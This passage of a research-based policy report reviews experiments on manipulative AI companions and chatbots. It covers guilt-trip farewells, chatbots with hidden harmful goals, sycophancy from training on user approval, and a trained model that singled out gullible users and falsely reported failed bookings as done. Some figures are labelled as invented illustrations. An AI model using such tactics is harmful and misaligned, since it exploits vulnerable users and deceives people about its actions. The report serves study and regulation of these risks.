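| Reply to the farewell | Seconds stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app | Company deserves to be sued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite or neutral goodbye | 16 | 0.23 | 46 | 17 |
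| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 43 | 17 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 | 37 |
| Pressure to respond | 55 | 1.46 | 60 | 20 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 0.98 | 48 | 16 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.93 | 70 | 31 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the polite goodbye did. The paper's most quoted result, an increase of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages people sent, and it is so large because hardly anyone answers a polite goodbye. The most effective tactic kept people 82 seconds longer than the polite goodbye, while the appeal to guilt, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!", kept them 26 seconds longer.

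In the invented figures for the bedtime example, a plea held a tired user nine minutes longer than a kind good night. Nothing in the experiment supports a number that high. But Jessie was a stranger, and someone who has confided in a companion for a year may find it harder to leave. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the fear-of-missing-out message worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so the tactic doesn't need much of a relationship. The experiment didn't test what a long relationship would add.

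De Freitas and colleagues asked participants how they had felt on reading Jessie's reply, and tested which feelings statistically accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity accounted for some of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out message, "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words under every tactic, but not for the extra time, which is consistent with people sending quick retorts. One asked, "Are you threatening me?" Enjoyment and guilt accounted for none of the extra engagement. Many people were being polite. Among 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, 43% included a courteous answer, and in 75% the person said again that they wanted to leave.

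One weakness of the experiment is that the polite goodbye closes the conversation, while the other replies leave something to respond to. Most people would respond to "One more thing" by asking what it was. Testing a question without emotional pressure, such as "Sleep well! Is tomorrow a big day?", would have shown how much of the effect comes from the pressure and how much from being asked a question. Participants were also leaving because the experimenters told them to, not because they were tired or had somewhere to be.

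The last two columns of the table only partly support the argument that competition will deter manipulation. Restraint and emotional neglect made people much more inclined to quit the app and to think that the company deserved to be sued, so a company that tracked cancellations might drop those tactics without any law. Fear of missing out, the most effective tactic, had neither effect, although people did rate it as more manipulative than the neutral reply. These are reactions to a fictional app, not real cancellations, but they suggest that competition would remove the cruder tactics and leave subtler ones such as fear of missing out.

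In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a summary for a Harvard webinar, De Freitas (2026) adds that curiosity is less likely to make people stay when they perceive a manipulative intent. This is encouraging for anyone who wants companies to disclose their tactics.

### Advice from a chatbot with a hidden goal

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a chatbot could lead people to worse decisions, a more serious influence than keeping them in a chat for another minute. The 233 participants were given imaginary dilemmas about either purchases or emotional problems, such as a conflict with someone. Each dilemma had one good option and three harmful ones, such as making an excessive purchase or blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after talking to a chatbot.

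The researchers assigned each person one of three chatbots. The neutral one tried to help. The manipulative one had a secret instruction to promote a harmful option. The third had the same instruction plus a list of established psychological tactics.

| Chatbot | Moved to a harmful option (purchases) | Moved to a harmful option (emotional) | Moved to the best option (purchases) | Moved to the best option (emotional) |
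|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 31.7% | 28.2% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% | 5.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 4.4% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases (35.8% for the neutral chatbot and 62.3% for the one with a hidden goal), but the gap is large in both sets of figures.

Adding the list of tactics hardly changed people's decisions, so a model given a goal can evidently find ways to reach it without one. When the third chatbot used its list, it used pleasant tactics more often than pressure. In the emotional dilemmas, 46% of its replies tried to make the person feel good and only 5% used guilt. A regulator looking only for guilt trips would have missed most of the tactics it used.

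Most participants didn't seem to notice the manipulation. In the emotional dilemmas, 86% of those who had talked to the manipulative chatbot called it helpful, compared with 87% for the neutral one. Fewer than one in ten mentioned any sign of an ulterior motive, though the researchers hadn't asked about motives directly. People were more suspicious about purchases, probably because they were familiar with sales tactics.

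The dilemmas were hypothetical, so a bad choice had no consequences for participants and they had little reason to resist. But Sabour and colleagues excluded people whose health might make them vulnerable to distress, and these people may be easier to influence than the participants.

Shen and colleagues, who devised the PUPPET taxonomy, had 1,035 people ask GPT-4o for everyday advice on topics such as loneliness, investing or data privacy. The model had a harmful hidden aim, a benevolent one or none, depending on the group. Before and after the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a related statement, such as "AI can provide emotional or mental health support".

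Ratings moved by about 16 points on average, counting movement in either direction, but the median change was close to zero. Some of the movement must come from people placing a slider slightly differently the second time. The average therefore doesn't measure how much a hidden goal changes minds.

Shen and colleagues ran several existing tests for manipulative language on all the conversations, and almost none of the scores correlated with how far people's beliefs moved. The one exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, which had a weak correlation of 0.14. Language models' direct predictions of the change were more accurate, with correlations between 0.38 and 0.46. An auditor who scans chat logs for manipulative phrases may therefore flag conversations that influenced nobody and miss ones that changed people's beliefs.

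People can resist manipulation when someone points it out. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, 488 people took advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. One group saw labels beside the chatbot's messages that named each tactic and the aim it served, and these labels cut the shift towards that aim by 78%. Presentation mattered in an early trial of the design with 12 people, who read short labels attached to individual messages but mostly ignored a side panel that listed everything the system had detected. Some found it overwhelming. The labels also made people find the advice less usable. That was appropriate because the chatbot was trying to mislead them, but false alarms could make people distrust good advice.

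### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

Companies were testing their influence on users' emotions long before current chatbots existed. In January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people for a week. Some saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand words they wrote. The largest effect in the study was 0.02 standard deviations.

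The experiment caused an outcry, mainly because Facebook had relied on its general terms of use instead of asking participants for specific consent. The experiment provides only weak evidence of power over users' emotions. The effect was tiny and detectable only because the sample was so large, and it was measured in the words people typed, which may not reflect how they felt.

The effects in the farewell experiments are much larger than that 0.02, but this doesn't show that chatbots are many times more powerful than news feeds. Getting someone to answer a message from Jessie is far easier than changing the emotional tone of what people write over a week, which is what Facebook was trying to do.

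### Four weeks with ChatGPT

Any emotional dependence develops over weeks or months, so experiments on single conversations can't detect it. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the first large trial to look for it, run by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic.

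The study's best-known result is that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people, even after the researchers adjusted for where each person had started. But the researchers didn't assign anyone to heavy use, so the chatbot need not have caused the loneliness. Someone going through a divorce that month, for example, might have talked to ChatGPT more and also become lonelier. The result is a good reason to monitor heavy users, but it can't show that cutting their use would help them.

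Random assignment makes it possible to test how the type of chatbot affects users. People assigned the expressive voice used it for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, about 40% more than the 4.4 minutes for text. Some of the difference may arise because speaking and typing take different amounts of time. Fang and colleagues also report that both voices led to slightly less loneliness and dependence than text, and that personal topics led to slightly more loneliness but less dependence than a free choice of topic.

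These last comparisons are less reliable than they look because the researchers adjusted them for time spent. If an expressive voice makes people talk for longer, and talking for longer makes them dependent, then comparing only people who talked for equal amounts of time would hide that harm. The adjusted figures show a voice's effect at a given amount of use, but a regulator wants to know its effect when people can use it as much as they like.

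Loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly across the whole trial over the month. Every participant used a chatbot, so there was no control group to compare them with, and either change might have happened anyway. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as possible causes.

### A chatbot that seeks a relationship

A larger British trial, reported by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the chatbot's warmth. The team found a pattern in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that corresponds to seeking a relationship with the user. Adding the pattern made the model joke, talk about its supposed feelings and show interest in the person, while subtracting it made the model cold and formal. Anthropic's researchers amplified emotion patterns in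 Claude in a similar way. The method let the team set the warmth at five levels and compare them.

The researchers assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one of the five levels. Each person talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or politics.

At first, people rated the warmer models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the advantage had shrunk to four points, because people had tired of the warm models and grown to like the cold ones. But the gap in attachment widened. Averaged over the month, users of the warm models were about six points sadder than users of the cold models when conversations ended, and their sadness grew faster. Most of the growth came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. Users of the warm models also said they were more likely to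 seek AI companionship in future.

Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between "wanting" and "liking", a pattern psychologists know from addiction. They classed 23% of participants as wanting the chatbot more while liking it less. For every 23 people who had a warm model instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. Among people who had a warm model and also talked about personal matters, it was one more person for every 11. These are trends in people's own ratings over a month, not a diagnosis. But because the evidence comes from random assignment, it is the best so far that a chatbot's manner can encourage attachment.

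Attachment peaked at a moderate level of warmth, and the warmest model put people off. By the researchers' estimate, the typical model released in 2025 was slightly less warm than the level that produced the most attachment, and models had been getting warmer.

On average, using the warm models for four weeks neither harmed nor improved people's mental health. The estimated difference in emotional health between users of the warm and cold models was zero, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations, which rules out all but very small average effects. The difference in social health, which covered loneliness and contact with other people, was also close to zero. Users of the warm models did feel a little better straight after a conversation, but this effect faded over the month.

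Discussing personal matters left people with slightly worse emotional health than discussing politics. A comparison with a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation suggests that talking about politics helped people somewhat, while talking about their problems made no difference. That comparison wasn't randomized, so its evidence is weak.

Coldness also had a drawback. At the end of the month, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to their model. Among those who did, 16% at the coldest setting felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings. A law that pushed companies towards curt replies such as "Okay. Good night." might leave some users feeling snubbed.

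An average effect of zero can hide a few people who benefit greatly and a few who are seriously harmed. Kirk and colleagues mention reports of mental health crises among vulnerable users. A trial of 2,000 adults from the general population is badly suited to finding effects that occur in one user in several thousand.

### Playing word games instead, or giving up AI

Comparing people who use chatbots with people who don't is a better test of whether chatbots cause loneliness. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, assigned people to talk to Replika or to play games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* summarises what appears to be the same trial. The trial followed 183 people for 21 days and found no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. People who wanted company tended to see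 the chatbot as more human, and people who saw it as more human reported that it had a greater effect on their dealings with others. A trial of this size could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to stop using AI assistants. They blocked access for two weeks in one group and for one day in the other. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, by about 0.1 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. The difference in loneliness was still there two weeks after the experiment ended. Mood, general well-being and hours worked didn't change.

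Productivity was the most frequent use of ChatGPT for 84% of these participants, and only about 3% of the conversations the researchers collected dealt with relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without AI they had asked family, friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have typed. If that is the explanation, a chatbot can reduce human contact without using emotional tactics, and a ban on tactics such as guilt trips would not prevent it.

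The effect is small, and participants reported their own loneliness knowing which group they were in. The two-week group could earn an $80 bonus and the one-day group less than $6, which may be why 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group. Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for the dropouts, but such adjustments can't fully make up for the missing data.

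Heavy use is correlated with loneliness. If hours of use were making people lonely, the heaviest users in this trial should have gained the most from stopping, but they gained no more than lighter users. People who had been using ChatGPT for more months or years did gain more. Participants gave up mostly practical use, and only for two weeks, so the trial can't settle how long evenings with a companion chatbot affect people. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat minutes per day as a measure of harm.

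### Is reading the user's emotions what does it?

None of the experiments described so far tests whether a system becomes more influential when it estimates a user's mood and responds to the estimate. Jessie gave everyone in a group the same reply, whatever their mood. Kirk and colleagues made the model warmer towards everybody. Sabour and colleagues used a chatbot that adjusted its tactics to the topic, with more urgency about purchases and more pleasantness about emotional problems, but they didn't compare it with one that ignored how the person felt.

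The closest evidence concerns chatbots tailored to a person's history or profile. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. For one group, the chatbot had access to earlier conversations. For another, it had a summary of a long survey about the person's life and personality. For the rest, it had no information about them.

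People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, by about the same amount in all three groups. Tailoring didn't increase closeness or make people accept more bad suggestions. If anything, people were less willing at first to act on advice from the tailored chatbots, perhaps because it's unsettling when a stranger seems to know you. People did share more personal details with the chatbot that had a memory as the days went on. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, too, giving the model a memory made little difference to attachment or well-being, although people saw the model as slightly more like a friend.

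A finding from Kirk and colleagues suggests that users could mistake a chatbot's general warmth for sensitivity to them personally. Among people whose model had no memory of them, those with a warm model rated it 13 points higher for personalisation, on a 100-point scale, than those with a cold model did.

However, a personality profile doesn't show a user's current mood. A system that reacts when someone is close to tears might be far more influential than one that knows only that they are introverted. During a small pilot, Akbulut and colleagues noticed that the model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, so they changed its instructions to prevent this before the main trial. This was responsible, but it means their results don't cover a chatbot that exploits users' emotions.

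A good test would need three groups. The first would get warm replies matched to each participant's own estimated mood, the second would get equally warm replies matched to another participant's mood, and the third would get neutral replies. Any difference between the first two groups would come from reading the person's mood correctly, and any difference between the last two would come from warmth. Running the test once with a system meant to help users and once with a system meant to increase engagement would also show whether better emotion inference helps users in the first case and works against them in the second, as the scoring formula for the bedtime replies predicts.

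### What the results mean for the rules

The findings support a duty of loyalty most strongly. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, giving the AI a secret goal made people's choices worse, and adding a list of tactics made almost no further difference. A law that banned only named tactics would leave a capable model free to find others, whereas a duty of loyalty applies to the goal itself. The farewell experiments support a narrower rule of the same kind, barring apps from obstructing users who have said they are leaving. A regulator could enforce that rule without deciding how much companionship is good for people.

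Supporters of notice and consent can point to the success of labels that identify a tactic as it happens. The trials give less support to consent given at the start. People in Kirk and colleagues' trial liked the warm models best on the first day, when an app would ask for permission, and became attached later. Consent would be more meaningful if the app asked again after a month and told users how their use had changed.

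The experiments found no average harm to mental health in general populations over periods of up to four weeks, which supports light regulation. It would be hard to justify a broad restriction on warmth with these results. The evidence gives less support to the argument that companies will police themselves, because the tactic that kept people engaged longest was also one that did the fictional company no harm.

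These experiments provide almost no evidence for or against a ban on emotion inference. The pleas in the farewell study worked without any estimate of the user's mood, so a ban on such estimates wouldn't have stopped them. Supporters of a ban mostly argue from privacy and the power of employers and schools, and none of these trials measured either. They would gain a strong argument if the three-group test showed that matching replies to a person's mood makes manipulation much more effective.

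## How training on user approval can produce manipulation, and how to test for it

In the experiments on farewells and hidden goals, researchers chose the manipulative tactics or gave the chatbot a harmful aim. A commercial chatbot can learn to manipulate people without anyone asking it to if its developer trains it on users' ratings or on how long they keep talking.

### How a thumbs-up can teach a guilt trip

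Suppose the app in the bedtime example has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and the developer uses the ratings to train the next version. Training could then go like this:

1. The model chooses its words partly at random, so it occasionally answers "good night" with a plea to stay. It has seen plenty of such pleas in human writing.
2. Most users find the plea odd and give it a thumbs-down. A few very lonely users like feeling wanted and give it a thumbs-up.
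3. Training makes the model more likely to write replies like those that earned a thumbs-up, and less likely to write the others.
4. The model learns from the whole conversation, so it becomes more likely to plead mainly in conversations like the ones where pleading worked, such as those with users who say they have nobody to talk to.
5. The new version pleads with those users more often. This produces more ratings to learn from, and the cycle repeats.

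The invented figures below show why training would favour this outcome. Of 1,000 users who say good night, 20 are very lonely.

| What the model does | Thumbs-up from 980 other users | Thumbs-up from 20 lonely users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends everyone a warm goodbye | 686 (70%) | 10 (50%) | 696 |
| Pleads with everyone | 392 (40%) | 18 (90%) | 410 |
| Pleads only with lonely users | 686 (70%) | 18 (90%) | 704 |

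Pleading only with lonely users earns the most approval. It beats the warm goodbye by eight ratings in 1,000, so the company would see a slight improvement in its average rating and no sign of a problem. Most users would never receive a plea, so they would have nothing to complain about.

Rewarding continued use can have the same effect, because a reward for any answer from the user, like Chai's, works like a thumbs-up for every reply that keeps the user talking.

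### Models that singled out susceptible users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested this process with simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the model on the ratings, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the cycle.

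At first, harmful replies could win over every simulated user. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the model learned to say that the booking had gone through.

The researchers then made only 2% of users in the therapy-style conversations susceptible, giving them background descriptions that implied they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still learned to target them when they weren't described as gullible, because other cues distinguished them.

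Two attempts to prevent this had limited success. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they were as much as 75% of the training data. Having a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking task, the model being trained stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of making them, which is harder to detect.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem. The model that targeted 2% of users scored about the same as it had before training, because the test questions didn't contain the cues that set off its harmful behaviour.

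The experiment shows that training on user approval can teach a model to target people, but not how often this happens in real products. The researchers chose situations in which users' approval conflicts with their welfare, and the simulated users rewarded bad advice more reliably than real people might. They got similar results with larger models of up to 27 billion parameters, though these are also small and old by current standards.

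Williams and colleagues think users' ratings are easier to exploit than those of paid raters. A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will score its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on raters in general. But users reveal their weaknesses in the conversation, so a model can learn to exploit those too.

### Whether real people reward flattery

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that real people prefer a flattering chatbot. The researchers first compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. One set of questions consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

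In the most realistic of their experiments, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those with the sycophantic chatbot became about 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted it more, rated its replies more highly and said they were more likely to use it again. A company that trained on these ratings would have rewarded the worse advice.

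The experiment had no neutral chatbot, because people tended to take neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from how people react to criticism. Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone in a separate experiment with written scenarios. A warm, human-like style had no significant effect on people's judgments of who was right. A rule making chatbots sound more like machines would not have removed the harm, which came from what the replies endorsed.

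### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that the chatbot praised everything they wrote. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives the example of a user who jokingly proposed opening a cafe that served soggy cereal. ChatGPT told them the plan had potential. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

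OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that, after an update, the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because the update also changed other things, including how the model used memory, it is not known how much of the effect came from the ratings.

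OpenAI's checks failed in much the same way as the benchmarks in the experiment with simulated users. The new version did well on automated tests, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. A small share of users tried it and seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users were also more likely to come back every day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that the model was too eager to validate people and keep them talking, but the company released it anyway.

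OpenAI said in its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials looked good. But chief executive Sam Altman said the version it restored was also "too sycophant-y".

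GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, validated users less and pushed back more against delusional beliefs. Some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by year's end. A company can evidently reduce sycophancy but may lose approval by doing so.

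### Warmth without ratings

Training a model to sound friendly can also make it more sycophantic, even if the training uses no ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing their content. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

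The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. When the question came with a statement that the user felt sad, the gap between the warm models and the originals grew to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no significant difference to it. (The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average for any of the four subjects.)

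The warm models were also worse at correcting users. If a sad user said they thought the Earth was flat, for example, a warm model might sympathise and agree. When users expressed both an emotion and a false belief, the warm models' error rate was 12.1 percentage points higher than the original models'.

Ibrahim and colleagues checked several other explanations for the warm models' loss of accuracy. Training on curt versions of the same replies didn't cause a similar loss, so the training process alone wasn't the cause. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but that explained little of the difference. They did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which scored lower on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often, so a developer who relied on such tests could easily miss the problem.

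One possible reason is that people often soften the truth to be kind, and the models learned to do the same from human writing. Warmth and accuracy may still be compatible. The researchers suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists. Instructing models to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training them to be warm.

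The results matter for any system that becomes gentler when a user is sad. A user who asks about a drug dose after an awful day needs the same answer as a cheerful user, and testers can check whether the system gives it by changing only the mood expressed in the question.

### Rules that require intent

These experiments raise a problem for laws that forbid only deliberate manipulation, as the EU AI Act does on one reading. Williams and colleagues had their trained model write out its reasoning before it replied to users. It almost always justified harmful advice as being good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had told it. A regulator who looked for malicious intent in this reasoning would therefore find mostly good intentions, even though the model was treating susceptible users worse. Written reasoning may also differ from whatever produced the reply.

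It would be more practical to ask what the developer knew or should have known. Anyone who trains a chatbot on approval has had public warning of the risk since at least 2024, and OpenAI's own staff raised concerns before the April 2025 release. A law could require companies that reward approval or continued use to test whether their systems exploit vulnerable people, and hold them responsible for problems a reasonable test would have found. Companies could still use ratings, which are often valuable because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

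### What current tests measure

The simplest tests send a model one message and grade its reply. DarkBench, a 2025 benchmark, uses this method to look for manipulative design patterns, including sycophancy and attempts to retain users. A single-turn test can catch a chatbot that begs the user to stay at the first goodbye, but not one that begs only after the user has declined to stay or spent an hour confiding in it.

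*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models in 1,000 scenarios, each a four-turn conversation. The scenarios covered emotional support, shopping, life planning, civic issues and decisions where the rules are unclear. A grader scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies, for a maximum of 150. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30. GPT-5.4 scored lower although it was about as capable, which suggests that more capable models don't have to be more manipulative.

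No model flatly denied a fact or doubled down on a falsehood, but subtler strategies, such as flattering feedback, were common. Emotional blackmail and encouraging dependence were most strongly linked to users giving up their own judgment.

But GPT-4o simulated all the users and also graded the conversations, so the results partly reflect how one old model reacts to and recognises manipulation. The grader also read the models' private reasoning, so a model could score badly for a thought that never reached the user. The scores are a poor guide to how often the models manipulate people in ordinary use, because each model received a hidden instruction setting its main objective.

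In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) used fixed rules instead of AI graders. In their sales task, for example, a scripted buyer asked five factual questions and a program checked the answers against the product's true specifications. They ran six models through 13,590 scenarios in six kinds of task, including bargaining, debate and sorting email.

A model's rank in one task was almost unrelated to its rank in another. The average rank correlation across pairs of the first five tasks was 0.055, on a scale where 1 means two tasks put the models in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated and −1 means they are reversed. The most manipulative model in the debate task was the least manipulative in the sales task. Correlations based on six models are imprecise, but the result is good reason to distrust any single manipulation score. None of the tasks involved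 a lonely user or a companion, so an app that passed them all could still plead with users to keep talking at bedtime.

In the largest test, reported in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) had 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India either discuss public policy, investments or food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics. They gave another version a hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone.

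In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to guilt or fear, compared with 8.8% from the other version. The two versions didn't differ significantly in how often they changed people's views, though both did better than the cards. Counting tactics therefore predicts influence poorly, as Shen and colleagues also found with their hidden-aim chatbots. A tactic can still be wrong when it fails, so a test should report separately how often a system tries to manipulate people and how often it succeeds.

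Akbulut and colleagues used an AI grader to find the tactics, after checking it against 5,401 human and expert judgments. Those judgments came from policy conversations, so the team didn't use the grader on the other two subjects. They also found more manipulative tactics with simulated users than with real ones, another reason for caution about tests like *CogManip*.

Parks and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores that show where a system fails, along with how well human graders agree. For a system that adapts to users' emotions, the most useful scores would compare how it treats people in different moods.

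### A worked audit of 2,000 farewells

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a companion app puts more pressure on distressed users than on calm ones when they say goodbye. The figures in this example are invented.

The app has asked a random group of consenting users to rate their mood each evening, so the auditor doesn't need to rely on the app's own estimates. The auditor draws 1,000 farewells from users who reported distress and 1,000 from users who reported calm, at most one per user. Two people grade the chatbot's reply to each farewell without seeing the earlier conversation or the mood rating. They count a reply as pressure if it asks the user to stay, says that leaving will hurt the chatbot, hints at something the user will miss, or ignores the goodbye. A single question about the user's safety doesn't count.

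| Users | Farewells | Replies with pressure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed | 1,000 | 84 | 8.4% |
| Calm | 1,000 | 52 | 5.2% |

The difference is 3.2 percentage points. To see how much of it could be chance, the auditor calculates the standard error, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of farewells in each group:

standard error = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] = √[0.084 × 0.916/1,000 + 0.052 × 0.948/1,000] ≈ 0.011

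Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 2.2 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.0 to 5.4 points. This range excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. With 100 farewells in each group, the margin would have been about seven points, and the auditor could have concluded very little.

The auditor should also look at the rates themselves. An app that pressured 30% of both groups would show no difference between them but would be much worse than this one.

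An average can also hide severe treatment of a few people. Suppose 50 of the distressed users had told the app they had no friends. If the app pressured 35 of them and about 49 of the other 950, the same rate as for calm users, the total would still be 84. The auditor should therefore decide before looking at the results which groups to examine separately, and collect extra farewells from the small ones.

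Replacing the human graders with an AI model would save money but could create a false result. Distressed users receive more sympathetic replies, such as "I'm here if you need me," which the AI grader might wrongly mark as pressure. If it did this for 3% of harmless replies to distressed users and none to calm users, these errors alone would produce a gap of nearly three percentage points between the two groups. A human check of a few hundred replies from each group would help catch this.

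Even a real difference might not come from the users' distress. Perhaps distressed users have longer conversations, and the app pressures anyone who has talked for an hour. The auditor can test this by removing the signs of distress from those users' conversations and running them through the system again. "I had an awful day and I'm going to bed" would become "I'm going to bed." If the rate of pressure falls to about 5%, the app was probably responding to the distress. If it stays near 8%, the cause is more likely something else about the conversations.

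### Removing the emotion estimate

The farewell audit measures the app's replies, but not whether users benefit from having their emotions estimated. A second test could randomly assign 4,000 consenting adults to use either the normal app or a version without the emotion estimate for four weeks. Both versions would still respond to signs of acute danger.

The company could switch off stored mood labels and voice analysis, but another model would have to rewrite each typed message in neutral terms first to hide the user's mood. Rewriting can't remove every sign of mood, because a message like "My mother died today" is sad however neutrally it is worded.

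At the end, the auditor compares the groups' daily time on the app and their ratings of their own wellbeing from 0 to 10. With 2,000 people in each group, the margin of error for each difference is 1.96 × s × √(2/2,000), where s is the standard deviation. In this example, s is 30 minutes for daily use and 2 points for wellbeing. These figures are invented too.

| Measure | With estimate | Without estimate | Difference (95% interval) |
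|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes a day | 31.0 | 27.0 | 4.0 (2.1 to 5.9) |
| Wellbeing | 6.20 | 6.25 | −0.05 (−0.17 to 0.07) |

Removing the estimate reduced use by four minutes a day but didn't measurably reduce wellbeing. Any average benefit is probably smaller than a tenth of a point, so the estimate seems to keep people in the app without doing them much good. The company would struggle to defend it as a feature for users.

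If wellbeing instead fell without the estimate, the company would have a good reason to keep it. If use fell as well, people might have been staying because the conversations helped them, and the farewell audit would help show whether pressure also played a part. If neither wellbeing nor use changed, the company could drop the estimate and collect less of users' intimate data.

### What an outside auditor would need

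Outsiders can open test accounts and say goodbye to a chatbot thousands of times, but this would probably miss a model that manipulates only a small group of users. Williams and colleagues point out that finding such behaviour requires testing the model on conversations like those it was trained on, which normally only the developer can do.

The auditor would therefore need a random sample of real conversations, with the version of the app that produced each reply. The auditor should draw the sample, because a company could leave out the worst cases without meaning to. Because these conversations are extremely private, the company could remove names and let the auditor read them only on the company's secure systems, and users should be able to keep their conversations out of the sample.

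The auditor would also need to know what the company rewarded in training, how it weighted each reward, and which rated conversations went into the training data. It would need records of user trials, including rejected versions and any objections from staff. OpenAI's trial results favoured the April update, and the clearest warning came from employees who thought it felt wrong.

An auditor would need access to the working system, including its hidden instructions, memory and any stored mood estimates, and permission to rerun conversations with changed inputs. Chat logs alone can show that distressed users received more pleas, but the auditor has to change the signs of distress to find out whether they caused the difference.

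## Protections for minors

Many people who would let an adult choose an AI companion that adapts to the user's moods would not let a 13-year-old choose one. Part of the reason is that children are less able to give informed consent. Even adults can struggle with a settings screen when they are tired, and children have had less time to learn how companies make money or how a good friend behaves. Children are also still learning to get on with other people, and a companion that never gets bored or takes offence may be poor practice.

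### Young users and why age matters

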